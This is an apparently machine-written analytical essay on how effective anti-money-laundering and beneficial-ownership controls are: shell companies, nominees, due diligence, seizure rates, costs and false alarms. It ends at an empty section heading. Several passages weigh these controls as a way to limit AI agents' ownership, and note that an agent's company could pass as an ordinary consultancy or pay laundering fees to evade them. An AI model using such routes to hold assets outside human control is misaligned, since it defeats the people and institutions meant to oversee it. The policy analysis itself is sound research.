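# How well anti-money-laundering and beneficial-ownership controls work, and what that implies for AI agents

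## How money-laundering and ownership controls are meant to work

Anti-money-laundering (AML) controls are legal duties to identify customers, monitor transactions, report suspicions and confiscate criminal proceeds. They fall mostly on banks, and to varying degrees on casinos, jewellers, lawyers and firms that create and sell companies. The United States began imposing them in 1970 with a law against tax evasion through foreign banks, and governments later used them against drug traffickers, corrupt officials and terrorists. A society that wanted to limit what AI agents can own and spend would probably rely on the same controls, so it matters how well they work on human criminals, the people governments built them for.

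An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, including transactions, to pursue a goal with little human direction. Some existing proposals would restrict such systems from owning property. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might lose influence to AI by small steps, lists "restricting AI ownership of assets or participation in markets" among the possible remedies. It describes limits on AI influence as mostly stopgaps, partly because they are much less effective if some countries don't adopt them. An Ohio bill would bar AI systems from owning property or leading a business (Strohacker, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, 2025). As introduced in the Ohio Legislature, it counts financial accounts as property and voids any appointment of an AI system as a company's officer, director or manager. The bill had its first two committee hearings in October and November 2025, according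 to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* (2025). A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives has much the same provisions.

Enforcing a ban on ownership by AI agents would require someone to notice when, for example, a company has a human director and a human shareholder but an AI agent actually decides what it buys. Staff at banks, company registries and law firms are best placed to notice, because they must already ask who really owns a company or an account.

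### Who writes the rules and who carries them out

The global standards come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that grew out of the 1989 Group of Seven summit in Paris. In *Money Laundering*, a long review of the controls and the research on them, Levi and Reuter (2006) write that France and the United States proposed the initiative, and that the founders agreed to leave out tax matters so that Switzerland could join. Before then, few countries had explicit controls against money laundering.

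The FATF sets standards but does not itself freeze money or prosecute anyone. It adopted its Recommendations in February 2012 and last amended them in June 2026 (FATF, 2012). Countries turn the Recommendations into law, using measures suited to their own circumstances. Private firms then do most of the checking, at their own expense, and public supervisors check the firms. The FATF and its regional sister bodies also have countries evaluated and rated. Since 1999 there has been a formal process for putting economic pressure on countries that do not comply, mainly by slowing their international transactions.

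This campaign has succeeded in changing statutes. In *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) scored the laws of 61 jurisdictions for each year from 1990 to 2015. Even the lowest scorers in 2015 had stricter laws than most of the top scorers in 1990. The scores cover only the laws themselves, and much can go wrong in putting them into practice at banks.

One built-in weakness is that the controls rely on firms to turn away customers they would earn money from keeping. Supervisors and penalties exist to correct for this, but supervisors have mixed motives too. Levi and Reuter point out that bank supervisors want the banks they oversee to survive, and may fear that handing evidence to prosecutors would harm a bank's customers. An indictment alone can threaten a firm's existence, as it did for the accounting firm Arthur Andersen when prosecutors charged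 it over Enron.

### One payment through the system

Suppose a contractor wins a road contract because a city official steered it to him, and he owes her $300,000. The bribery is the *predicate offence*, the crime that produced the money. Laundering law covers only the proceeds of offences it lists, so legislators have to act first. If a crime is not on the list, moving its proceeds is not laundering, and the later steps have no legal basis. When Levi and Reuter wrote, countries still disagreed about whether tax evasion belonged on the list.

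The official could have the money paid into an account in her own name. That may already count as laundering in law, where the term is much broader than in everyday use. But it would leave her with $300,000 that she cannot explain. She wants to spend it as though she had earned it honestly, which is easier if the money appears to belong to somebody else.

So the official buys a *shell company*, which has no substantive business but can still hold accounts and assets. Findley and colleagues say this costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days. The seller is a *corporate service provider*, a firm that forms and sells companies for clients. Findley and colleagues reproduce one provider's sales pitch, which described a corporation as "a fall guy, a servant, a good friend or a decoy". She also arranges for a *nominee*, a person listed in the records as director or shareholder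 on behalf of someone else. The FATF considered nominees enough of a problem that it added definitions of them to its standards in 2022.

The company provider is now supposed to identify the *beneficial owner*, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company, even if a nominee is its legal owner. In practice this mostly means demanding a copy of the owner's passport. In some countries the company must also report its beneficial owner to an official database called a *beneficial-ownership register*, which is only as reliable as the checks on what companies report. The control fails if the provider asks for no documents, or files the nominee's passport as the owner's. Police who later come across the company will then find a name, an address and a registration number, but nothing that links it to the official. She may not even need a careless provider. When Findley and colleagues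 tried to list the sellers, they found that in many jurisdictions nobody regulates the trade, and any person or firm can form and sell shell companies.

She could also have gone to a lawyer. Law, accountancy and estate agency are *gatekeeper professions*, meaning professions outside banking whose services can give criminal money access to companies and assets. In 2003 the FATF called on countries to extend preventive duties to lawyers, notaries, accountants and company providers for certain kinds of work. Countries have done so very unevenly.

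The controls are heaviest when the company opens a bank account. The bank must carry out *customer due diligence* (often called "know-your-customer checks"), which means establishing who the customer is, who owns it and what risk it poses. According to Levi and Reuter, the bank has to identify both the account holder and the beneficial owner, obtain proof of identity and address, and keep checking whether the account's activity fits the customer's circumstances. If the bank is not satisfied on these points, regulators generally expect it to decline the business. In theory, some offenders will not apply once they know they must hand over information, and the bank will reject others after checking them.

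A bank's controls can fail because it opens an account without finding out whose it is, or because it knows the owner but doesn't ask about the money. Riggs Bank in Washington made no proper inquiries into large flows through accounts connected with Augusto Pinochet, the former president of Chile, and President Obiang of Equatorial Guinea. It paid $25 million for regulatory violations and $16 million for criminal ones. Banks also turn away harmless people, though this rarely makes the news. People with no passport, or with no utility bill in their own name, have trouble opening accounts. Levi had to have his children prove their identities to a bank where they were already customers.

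No bank can investigate everybody, so the standards set out a *risk-based approach*, under which firms should check riskier customers more closely than others. A new consultancy with a nominee director and a single client that depends on public contracts should get more scrutiny than a pensioner's savings account. In 2025 the FATF strengthened the other half of the principle by requiring countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is lower. The approach is sensible but awkward to apply. Levi and Reuter warned early on that a bank may confuse the risk that a customer is laundering money with the risk that a regulator will punish the bank, though the two call for different behaviour. A complete file protects the bank from the regulator even if nobody has thought about what is in it. Fifteen years later Marcus Pleyer, then the FATF's president, complained that most supervisors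 and compliance officers "take a basic tick-box approach" (quoted by Findley and colleagues).

The $300,000 arrives with an invoice for consulting services. The bank is now supposed to compare the payment with what it knows about the customer and ask for an explanation if they do not fit. In Levi and Reuter's simplest case, a woman who suddenly deposits a million dollars, especially in cash, had better be able to account for it. The official's bribe is harder to detect because bank staff see only a consultancy receiving a consulting fee. If the money has already passed through other companies and countries, even a well-intentioned bank may have no reason to suspect it, so the control can fail without the bank breaking any rule.

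If a member of staff does become suspicious, the bank must file a *suspicious transaction report*, called a suspicious activity report in the United States. The report goes to a national authority, usually a financial intelligence unit, which analyses reports and passes useful information to investigators. It states a suspicion and is not proof. Banks can fail by filing too few reports or too many. Some report anything that might later embarrass them, which spares them penalties and the cost of reviewing cases properly. Others select cases carefully and risk a reprimand for what they left out. Even an accurate, prompt report may go unread. Levi and Reuter found that the American authorities had more reports than they could use efficiently.

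Countries handle these reports differently. In Levi and Reuter's comparison, a report in Austria, Germany, Liechtenstein or Switzerland automatically froze the account for several days while a prosecutor decided whether to open a case. Australia, Canada and the United States collected far more data and searched it for patterns. A freeze is temporary, and to take the money permanently, investigators normally have to connect the payment to the bribe and the company to the official, prosecutors have to win a conviction, and a court has to order confiscation. After the conviction, the burden of proof often shifts to the official, who must show that the money is clean. Many cases may never get that far, because the money may have left the country before anyone read the report, or the trail may stop at the nominee. States recover very little this way compared with criminal incomes.

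### Refusing, detecting, punishing, recovering

Levi and Reuter divide the anti-money-laundering system into two pillars. Prevention consists of due diligence, reporting, supervision and sanctions on firms that neglect their duties. Enforcement consists of the list of predicate offences, investigation, prosecution and confiscation. This division reflects which agencies do what. To judge results, it is more useful to ask what a control does to the person it targets. It can refuse her entry, so that she never gets the company or the account; detect her, so that some authority knows what she has done; punish her or the firm that served her; or recover the money.

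Controls can lead to punishment even when they fail to stop transactions or detect them promptly. In 2005 the Dutch bank ABN AMRO had to pay $80 million, partly for breaching sanctions on Libya and Iran, and partly because it had let people from Russia and other former Soviet republics move $3.2 billion to shell companies in the United States in little more than a year. The bank had repeatedly failed to refuse the transfers, and they were detected late. A fine on a bank recovers nothing from its customers, but it may make other banks more careful. When American prosecutors went after the Bank of Boston in the 1980s for failing to report cash transactions, many other banks came forward with their own lapses and tightened their routines.

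Evidence on AML controls often covers only some of these functions, and a result about one is easily mistaken for a result about all. Researchers who write to company providers under invented names learn how often providers refuse. Conviction statistics measure punishment, and totals of confiscated assets measure recovery. A country could confiscate almost nothing because its banks let in little dirty money, or because they are so careless that nobody finds it. Refusal is the hardest of the four functions to observe, since offenders who expect to be turned away may never apply and so appear in no record.

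Which function matters most depends on what the controls are for. Detection may be enough for a police force, since a bank record can help convict someone of bribery even after the money is gone. If the purpose is to keep money and companies out of particular hands, refusal and recovery do that directly. Detection then helps only if somebody acts on it before the money is spent, and punishment helps only if the threat of it changes what the customer or the bank does.

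## How much criminal money is seized

Researchers and governments quantify recovery more often than any other function. Their measure, the *interception rate*, is the value of criminal proceeds that authorities seize or confiscate, divided by the estimated value of the proceeds that criminals generate or launder. Published rates range from 0.1% to a little over 4%. Much of this variation arises because authors define the numerator and denominator differently.

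If police freeze $60,000 of the city official's $300,000 bribe in her shell company's account, and a court confiscates half of that two years later, the interception rate is 20% based on the amount frozen and 10% based on the amount confiscated. But if she had taken $100,000 of the bribe in cash and spent it, only $200,000 would have needed laundering. The same two sums would be 30% and 15% of that smaller base, and all four rates would correctly describe the same case.

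### The global estimate

The best-known estimate of the share of criminal money seized worldwide is 0.2%, from *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011) by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). For the denominator, UNODC gathered earlier estimates of criminal income, converted them to shares of GDP and pooled the results. It concluded that criminals took in about $2.1 trillion in 2009, or 3.6% of world GDP (range 2.3% to 5.5%). About $1.6 trillion of this, or 2.7% of GDP (range 2.1% to 4%), was available for laundering through the financial system. The $2.1 trillion excludes tax evasion, according to the UN Information Service's *UNODC Estimates that Criminals may have Laundered US$ 1.6 Trillion in 2009* (2011).

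UNODC used US State Department data, which showed that authorities had seized about $3.1 billion in connection with money laundering in 38 of the 62 countries analysed. That is 0.19% of $1.6 trillion.

More than 80% of the $3.1 billion came from North America, which leaves at most about $600 million for the rest of the world. A few years later, Europol put the amount frozen in the EU alone at €2.4 billion a year. Some of the difference may come from definitions, since a country can freeze a burglar's savings without calling it a laundering case, but the UN's $3.1 billion total is almost certainly too low.

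UNODC compared its result with the seizure rates for drugs. Authorities seize more than 20% of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40% of its cocaine, so UNODC asked whether launderers are that much smarter than traffickers or whether something is wrong with the control system. Criminal money is also harder to seize than drugs. A customs officer who finds cocaine in a container can seize it immediately, while a bank employee looking at an official's consulting fee has no such clear evidence of a crime.

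### The European estimates

The first attempt at a comparable European figure was Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016). Europol, the EU's police agency, surveyed the national offices that trace criminal property. Twenty-one offices supplied values for frozen assets, but only 15 did so for confiscated assets. Europol calculated the shares of GDP that the responding countries froze and confiscated, and assumed that the same shares held for the whole EU. On that basis, it estimated that EU countries froze €2.4 billion and confiscated €1.2 billion a year between 2010 and 2014. It compared these amounts with an estimate by the research centre Transcrime that illicit markets in the EU generate about €110 billion a year, which puts the share frozen at 2.2% and the share confiscated at 1.1%.

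Europol's 1.1% is more than five times UNODC's 0.2%, but much of the gap comes from different estimates of how much criminal money there is. Europol's rate uses Transcrime's estimate of criminal income, which equals 0.9% of EU GDP, while UNODC's estimate of laundered money equals 2.7% of world GDP. Dividing Europol's confiscations by 2.7% of EU GDP lowers the rate from 1.1% to about 0.3%. In a footnote, Europol attributes the difference to its having divided by all criminal proceeds rather than only laundered ones, but that would lower its rate, because criminals generate more money than they launder.

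The European estimate of how much is seized may be too low. Some countries return seized money to victims before trial and never count it in their confiscation statistics. Europol also dropped the highest and lowest values for each year before averaging, to keep the estimate conservative. One office reported €9.1 billion in frozen assets for 2010, and the highest value in every year was at least €4.4 billion, which is more than Europol's estimate for the entire EU. These values may be stocks of property built up over many years, since Europol notes that some offices supplied stock data. But if the €4.4 billion reported for 2013 was all frozen that year, adding it to what the other offices reported brings the total frozen that year to nearly 6% of €110 billion.

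Europol has since replaced this estimate. Its *European Financial and Economic Crime Threat Assessment 2023* uses data from 24 member states, where authorities seized at least €4.1 billion a year on average in 2020 and 2021. Estimated revenue from nine criminal markets is €92 billion to €188 billion a year, which gives a seizure rate of 2.2% to 4.4%. Europol nevertheless concludes that the true rate is below 2%, because it considers even €188 billion "undoubtedly an underestimation". Its evidence is that one large operation alone brought in almost €900 million. This is weak support, since that sum is less than 0.5% of €188 billion. The conclusion is still plausible, because criminal revenue would only have to exceed €205 billion for the rate to fall below 2%, and nine markets can't cover every profitable crime.

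The "below 2%" figure is a judgement about seizures, many of which courts later reverse or reduce. In the 2016 survey, about half of the frozen value ended in confiscation. If that still holds, courts permanently take something like 1.1% to 2.2% of the revenue from the nine markets. Agence Europe's *European ministers make better recovery of criminal assets a priority* calls the figure of less than 2% a confiscation rate, though it refers to seizures. Europol also reports that seizures have almost doubled since the earlier survey, but some of that growth may come from the change in method, because the earlier averaging left out so much money.

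There seems to be no official successor to the UN's figure for the world as a whole.

### Where "2 to 5% of GDP" came from

UNODC noted that its estimate of laundered money, 2.7% of world GDP, falls within the "consensus range" of 2% to 5% associated with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). That range goes back to a speech that Michel Camdessus, then the IMF's managing director, gave to the FATF in Paris in February 1998. In *Address by Michel Camdessus*, Camdessus (1998) said that "2 to 5 percent of global GDP would probably be a consensus range". He gave no method and did not say whose consensus it was, so the range does little to confirm UNODC's estimate. In the same sentence, he warned that the IMF could not guarantee the accuracy of its figures and said his audience surely had a better evaluation.

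Two decades later, Global Issues' *Stopping Criminals from Laundering Their Trillions* (2019) presented the range, worth $1.6 trillion to $4 trillion a year, as a recent United Nations estimate and omitted the warnings.

The most basic complaint about the range is that nobody can check it. Reuter writes in *Anti-money laundering overkill?* that there are no systematic estimates of the scale of laundering. The total also depends heavily on what is counted. UNODC estimates that adding tax and customs offences would push it towards or past the top of the IMF range, while counting only the laundered proceeds of transnational crime would lower it to about 1% of GDP. Researchers who try to include money moved through false trade invoices get different totals. UNODC's agreement with Camdessus is also weaker evidence than it seems, because UNODC pooled existing estimates, and some of the same guesses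 may lie behind both numbers.

### Varying both terms

Ronald Pol, a former lawyer who studies AML policy, estimates an even lower global rate than the UN's. His *Anti-money laundering* (2020) puts the controls' impact on criminal finances at less than 0.1%. This is based on about $3 billion intercepted out of an estimated $3 trillion a year, according to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021). In his abstract, reproduced in The Jolly Contrarian's *Anti-money laundering*, Pol concedes that the data are poorly validated and that "findings cannot be definitive".

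Pol's earlier work gives a reason to doubt the figure of $3 billion. *Ron Pol details his research* describes a 2018 study that used countries' own data and found national rates between 0.1% and 3.3%. It also gives a calculation for the United States, which confiscated $4.4 billion to $4.6 billion in 2014, about 1.2% of the estimated $364 billion in proceeds. One country therefore took more in that year than Pol's later figure allows for the whole world. Adding the €4.1 billion that Europol counted in the EU brings the total to roughly $9 billion. This sum mixes different years, and seizures with confiscations, but it shows that $3 billion is probably too low by a factor of three or more.

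The table below divides three numerators by four denominators from UNODC's estimates for 2009. The numerators are the UN's $3.1 billion, the rough American and European total of $9 billion, and a deliberately generous $30 billion, about ten times the UN's count.

| Criminal money per year | $3.1 billion seized | $9 billion seized | $30 billion seized |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.58 trillion (laundered proceeds of transnational crime only) | 0.5% | 1.6% | 5.2% |
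| $1.2 trillion (low estimate of all laundered money) | 0.3% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| $1.6 trillion (best estimate of all laundered money) | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| $3.2 trillion (high estimate of all proceeds) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The highest rate in the table is about 5%, and it combines the most generous figure for seizures with the narrowest definition of criminal money. The claim that criminals keep the great majority of their income therefore still holds. To capture a tenth of $1.6 trillion, authorities would have to seize $160 billion a year, more than fifty times what UNODC counted. The gap is smaller in Europe, where capturing a tenth of Europol's range would mean seizing €9 billion to €19 billion a year, two to five times what member states reported.

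More specific claims are less reliable. UNODC's statement that authorities seize less than 1% of criminal money is false in four of the twelve cells. Saying that Europe recovers five times as much as the world average, or that the rate has risen from 1% to 2%, makes no sense because a change of denominator can produce either result.

The table also helps in assessing a claim that circulated in 2025. Maryland Today, the University of Maryland's news service, wrote in *Banks’ Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* that banks spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year to intercept criminal money, "but less than 5% is ultimately recouped". The article was about Nazzari and Reuter (2025), *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, a successor to Levi and Reuter's review. Neither the paper's abstract nor Sharman's (2025) account of the paper in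 *The Sixth Bahamas Conference on Financial Crime* contains such a percentage.

All the main estimates are below the 5% ceiling: 0.1%, 0.2%, 1.1% and even the top of Europol's newer range. Quoting 5% as a new measurement of how much authorities recover would be a mistake, because that would be 25 times UNODC's rate. The sentence is also ambiguous, since "less than 5%" could mean less than 5% of the banks' spending. That would also be true on Pol's figures, which put recoveries at about 1% of what firms spend on compliance.

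### What the controls cost for each dollar recovered

Pol puts compliance costs at more than $300 billion a year, a hundred times the $3 billion recovered, with another $8 billion in penalties on businesses. Both figures in this ratio are uncertain, as they are in the interception rate. *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, from the London defence and security think tank RUSI, cites an estimate of just over $200 billion for 2023. Sharman reports that Nazzari and Reuter consider the costs high but impossible to quantify. If costs are $200 billion, the ratio is about 22 to 1 with $9 billion in recoveries and about 7 to 1 with $30 billion. Costs exceed recoveries on any of these assumptions, but "a hundred times" depends on pairing a high cost estimate with a low recovery figure.

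Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering*, separates what anti-money-laundering policy has cost since it began from what governments and firms would save by stopping it now. The cost of setting up a financial intelligence unit in every country counts towards the first total but not the second, because nobody would get that money back.

Neither total shows whether the policy is worth having, because AML controls might also discourage crime or help convict criminals, which recoveries don't measure. Launderers do seem to bear real costs. Moneyness (2023), a blog about money and payments, cites six Dutch police investigations in which smuggling cash from the Netherlands to Colombia cost 10% to 15% of its value, well above any of the main estimates of the share criminals lose to seizure.

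### Money that never needs laundering

Another objection is that a good deal of criminal money never enters a bank. UNODC tried to allow for this in a model of the cocaine trade. It assumed that traffickers spend about as much on living as the average person in the same country, and that only income above that level is available for laundering. A street dealer with a modest income spends most of it on rent and shopping, while an importer who makes several million dollars has most of it left over. On these assumptions, 46% of retail profits and 92% of wholesale profits were available for laundering. For the trade as a whole, the share was 62%, or about $53 billion of $84 billion.

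In Sharman's summary, Nazzari and Reuter go further, suggesting that most drug proceeds may not need laundering through the formal financial system, because dealers are paid in cash and spend it on new stock and living expenses. This view conflicts with UNODC's model on how much drug money reaches the banks, and neither is based on direct observation of what dealers do with their money.

If Nazzari and Reuter are right, seizures should be divided by a smaller total. Halving UNODC's $1.6 trillion would double its seizure rate, from 0.2% to 0.4%. That would make banks look slightly better, since they can't be blamed for money they never handled, but criminals would keep just as much. A dealer who lives on cash escapes the AML system as fully as one who fools a bank, and usually with less effort.

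So the objections change the rate by a large factor, but recovery still takes only a small share of criminal income. That share is an average, and the losses are probably uneven: a rate of 2% is likely closer to one criminal in fifty losing everything than to every criminal losing 2%. Pol, one of the system's harshest critics, accepts that its effect on the individual criminals it identifies "truly is significant".

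Authorities might recover far more than 2% of an AI agent's money if they already knew about the agent and were searching for the money, but they would recover nothing if the agent's company looked like any other consultancy and nobody was searching.

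## Deterrence, detection and convictions

AML controls can hurt criminals without seizing their money, so a low interception rate does not prove that the controls are useless. The city official might refuse the $300,000 because she is afraid of having to explain it. She might accept it and pay a quarter of it to the people who hide it for her. Or she might spend it all and then go to prison for bribery because of a bank's report.

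In an interview in ACC Docket's *“Almost Completely Ineffective” Money Laundering Regulations*, Pol still defends the interception rate as "a useful proxy indicator toward outcomes" for rules meant to disrupt profitable crime. He has a point about confiscation, since a criminal who expects to lose 1% of her income has little reason to give up crime. But the rate leaves out prison sentences and launderers' fees, so researchers have to measure their effects separately.

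### The 2025 review

Nazzari and Reuter's 86-page review of the evidence found "no evidence that money laundering is declining or becoming more difficult or expensive". According to Maryland Today, the review draws on financial documents and news articles and is the first empirical assessment of the global anti-money-laundering system since Reuter's earlier one.

Calling the controls a failure would overstate this finding, because their effects are unclear. Reuter himself told Maryland Today that the results of the global effort were "somewhere between disappointing and wretched", but Sharman reports that the paper treats any verdict, good or bad, as tentative because the data are so poor. For example, UNODC's range for laundered money is so wide that a fall of a fifth, from 3.4% to 2.7% of world GDP, would stay within it. Ferwerda (2026) writes in *The money laundering market* that it is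 not clear whether stricter controls have affected the supply of laundering services, raised their price or made societies safer.

At a conference session on the paper in January 2025, the FATF's vice-president, Jeremy Weil, replied that the system was a work in progress. The FATF had been at work for 35 years by then, so his reply is less convincing than another objection raised at the session, that nobody knows what the world would look like without the controls. That objection is correct, but it applies equally to claims that the controls work.

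Nazzari and Reuter blame both governments and banks. The United States and other rich countries pushed poorer ones to adopt the rules but didn't adopt important parts themselves, such as duties for American lawyers. Supervisors were too weak to counter banks' interest in keeping profitable customers. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?*, almost every large bank in the United States and Western Europe has paid fines for laundering violations, and many of the violations involved the board of directors.

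Heavy fines could also be a sign that enforcement works, because a country that never inspected its banks would have no fines to report. But policymakers expected banks to comply partly to protect their reputations, and studies of share prices give this idea little support. Large fines seem either to have no effect on a bank's share price or to raise it, perhaps because investors had feared worse.

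The review is more favourable about detection. In the United States, suspicious activity reports often help investigations of drug traffickers, human smugglers and other criminals who launder large sums. The reports add details or corroborate what investigators already have. Levi and Reuter reached a similar conclusion in 2006, though they thought the controls helped to prosecute fewer people than supporters of "follow the money" methods expected. Corroboration is useful, but it usually depends on an investigation already being under way.

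### The price of laundering

If the controls have made laundering riskier, launderers should charge more for it. Their price could combine the threat of prison, the risk of confiscation and the difficulty of finding a cooperative banker in one number, even if authorities never seized anything. According to Ferwerda, the price would reflect the risk if the market were competitive and everyone in it were fully informed.

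*Name Your Price* (Nazzari and Favarin, 2026) has the best data on launderers' fees, drawn from 88 large American criminal cases between 2007 and 2024. The median fee was 8% of the amount laundered overall, 7% for drug trafficking and for fraud, and 26% for cybercrime. The preprint used 90 cases and had slightly different medians, 9% overall and 25% for cybercrime. Ferwerda cites these earlier figures and notes that only nine of the cases involved cybercrime.

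At a fee of 8%, the official would keep $276,000 of her $300,000, so the fee is a weak deterrent. But it may cover only part of the job. Ferwerda distinguishes a laundering *step*, such as carrying cash across a border, from a complete *cycle*, after which nobody can trace the money back to the crime. Suppose a trafficker's money needs four steps and each launderer keeps 7%. The trafficker keeps 0.93⁴, or about 75%, of the money, so he has paid about 25%, nearly as much as a cybercriminal who pays 26% for a complete cycle. The court data contain little information about how much of the process each fee covered, so the apparent gap between drug and cybercrime fees may not exist.

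Launderers' fees also leave out what the criminal pays to other people. A launderer who passes off drug cash as a bar's takings might charge only for setting up the business. The criminal still has to cover the bar's running costs and, in the United States, 21% federal tax on the drug cash reported as profit.

High laundering fees wouldn't prove that the controls work either, because two other factors could keep fees high even when the risk of arrest is low. Criminals can't openly ask for quotes, so a launderer may face little competition. Large criminal earnings are also nearly worthless until somebody launders them, so Ferwerda expects criminals to keep buying the service even if it becomes much more expensive.

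A rise in the price of the same service as controls tightened would be better evidence of deterrence, but a single median for 18 years can't show that. The cases also all come from criminal proceedings, so the data exclude launderers who weren't caught, and they may charge quite different fees.

Ferwerda also suggests looking at launderers' methods, since effective controls should force them to invent new ones. They have invented some, but they still mix criminal money with the takings of cash businesses and disguise it as loans. This might mean that the old methods still work, or that police mostly recognise those and miss the rest.

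If demand for laundering is as insensitive to price as Ferwerda thinks, even successful controls might not reduce the amount laundered. They would make crime less profitable, which would help to discourage it, but they would do much less to keep money away from an AI agent, since an agent that paid a 25% fee could still spend the other 75%.

### Reports and convictions

International evaluators use the number of suspicious transaction reports as a measure of success, and reports are easier to count than deterred criminals. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, tested whether more reports lead to more convictions.

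The study combined Europol's counts of reports for 28 EU countries, including the United Kingdom, from 2006 to 2014 with laundering convictions up to 2016 from a European collection of crime statistics. Conviction data are missing for 129 of the 308 country-years, including every year for France, Greece, Latvia, Luxembourg and Malta. Because cases take time, the study compared each year's reports with convictions up to five years later.

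Their basic model is

convictions = A × reports^β

with both quantities measured per 100,000 people. If β is 1, doubling the reports doubles the convictions. If β is 0.5, doubling the reports raises convictions by about 40%. When Jensen and colleagues pooled all countries and years, β came out between 0.27 and 0.49, so more reports went with more convictions, but with diminishing returns.

Pooling combines countries with very different laws about what banks must report, so the next version of the model gave each country its own A, which controls for any difference between countries that stays constant over time. The link became stronger. For convictions one year after the reports, β was 0.71, so a doubling of reports in a country went with about 64% more convictions.

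But reports and convictions were both rising over the period. Reports per head grew by almost 240% in the average country between 2006 and 2014. When Jensen and colleagues added a common time trend to the model, β fell from 0.71 to 0.16 and was no longer statistically significant. The link also lost significance at the other time lags. Jensen and colleagues suspect that political pressure drove both trends by leading banks to report more and, separately, prosecutors to give laundering cases a higher priority.

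The study's estimate of 0.16 has a standard error of 0.16, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.15 to 0.47. Doubling the reports could therefore plausibly leave convictions anywhere from 10% lower to 39% higher. This is good evidence that convictions do not rise in proportion to reports, but extra reports may still have a moderate benefit.

The model also treats all convictions as equal, whether the case involved a few thousand euros or a few million, and it omits convictions for other crimes, which could matter a lot. *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* (Ferwerda, 2018) reports that Irish officials said they normally don't add a laundering charge when they are already prosecuting the underlying crime, because it complicates the case. A report that exposed a drug trafficker in Ireland might therefore never produce a laundering conviction.

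So the European result is compatible with the American evidence that reports help investigators. A large file of reports can help police who look up a suspect, even if another hundred thousand reports would add very little.

Jensen and colleagues doubt that the reports could deter criminals without convictions. Banks generally aren't allowed to tell customers that they have reported them, so a launderer whom nobody investigates may never find out. A very large number of reports might even help launderers by making their transactions harder to pick out. Jensen and colleagues cite a theoretical model by the economist Előd Takáts in which heavy fines for failing to report lead banks to "cry wolf", reporting so much that the reports lose their value. In the United States, the number of reports rose without an increase in convictions, which fits the model.

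### False alarms

Most alarms would be false even if banks had no reason to report too much, because launderers are rare among bank customers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bank has 1 million customers, 1,000 of whom are laundering money, and its software flags 90% of the launderers and 2% of everyone else. The bank then flags 900 launderers and 19,980 innocent customers, so about 4% of its alarms are correct. If it closed every flagged account, about 22 innocent people would lose their accounts for each launderer who did.

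The bank could make the software less sensitive. If it flagged 50% of launderers and 0.2% of other customers, it would raise 500 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones. Four out of five alarms would still be wrong, and half of the launderers would go unnoticed. Rarer targets make the problem worse. If the bank were looking for 100 accounts secretly run by AI agents, a test as accurate as the original one would flag 90 of them and 19,998 ordinary customers.

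A false alarm does little harm if an investigator only reviews the account, but banks sometimes close it. Maryland Today describes Alida, a retired woman whose card stopped working while she was buying groceries. Her bank was closing her account because of a suspicious $10,000 deposit, and a lawyer later established that she was a victim of identity theft. No other bank in Maryland would accept her, and she couldn't access her Social Security money. The dispute took 16 months to resolve.

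We can't tell from one case how common such closures are, but banks have an incentive to close accounts too readily, because a bank risks a large fine if it keeps a launderer and loses very little if it drops a pensioner. According to Sharman, banks have responded to the threat of fines by cutting off whole classes of customers, such as firms that send migrants' money home. Reuter gives the example of a Somali refugee whose bank won't transfer money to his family because it can't rule out that the money will reach terrorists. South Sudan has also had trouble getting international finance, and has received less development aid, because it can't meet the FATF's standards.

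American regulators have acknowledged the problem. In April 2026 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network proposed giving banks more discretion over where to focus their efforts, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* Supporters of a companion proposal expect it to reduce the number of low-risk customers who lose banking services because they were wrongly flagged. That will depend on whether banks believe supervisors will forgive honest mistakes.

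### Could the benefits cover the costs?

The strongest argument for the controls is that they serve several purposes. Judge and Kashyap (2024) credit the American system with a pivotal role in law enforcement and with helping to fight corruption abroad and apply sanctions. Ferwerda adds that criminals who have escaped detection must "come up for air" when they want to spend their money, which gives police a second chance to catch them. In the 1980s the Medellín cartel had trouble finding launderers and ended up using a laundering service run by undercover American agents.

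That operation was a great success, but it is one case from four decades ago. Ferwerda's 2018 study cites a review by Geiger and Wuensch, who found at best a weak link between detecting laundering and a better chance of detecting the underlying crime. American agencies fighting illicit finance do not collect the information needed to judge their performance, according to the Government Accountability Office, as reported by The Regulatory Review.

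In the same study, Ferwerda tried to add up the costs and benefits for a hypothetical EU country of 10 million people. The controls cost about €44 million a year, more than four-fifths of it for private firms' duties and the supervision of those firms. They bring in about €0.47 million in confiscated money. This figure is low partly because Ferwerda tried to exclude money that courts could have confiscated for the original crime anyway.

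Comparing €44 million with €0.47 million leaves out most of what the controls are for. Ferwerda could not estimate the value of any reduction in crime, and he had no figures for lost privacy or harm to legitimate customers. The costs he did estimate are also uncertain. His range for supervision runs from €0.3 million to €112 million, and his figure for private firms comes from a single Dutch estimate for 2007.

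Transcrime estimates criminal income in the EU at €110 billion, or about €2.2 billion for a country of 10 million. If each euro of criminal income does at least a euro of harm, the controls would cover Ferwerda's €44 million by preventing 2% of that income. A reduction that small could easily occur without being detectable.

If the controls cost more, they have to prevent more crime to be worthwhile. Ferwerda (2014), in *Cost-benefit analysis*, put the total cost for the 27 EU countries at about €2 billion a year. Nazzari and Reuter say the global cost is "surely in the hundreds of billions of dollars". At $200 billion a year, the controls would have to prevent crime worth almost 10% of UNODC's $2.1 trillion estimate of criminal income. Many cost estimates come from the financial industry, which has a reason to exaggerate them, so the 10% threshold may be too high. But no study has shown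 that the controls reduce crime by even 2%, and neither figure includes the harm to customers like Alida.

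## International ratings of effectiveness

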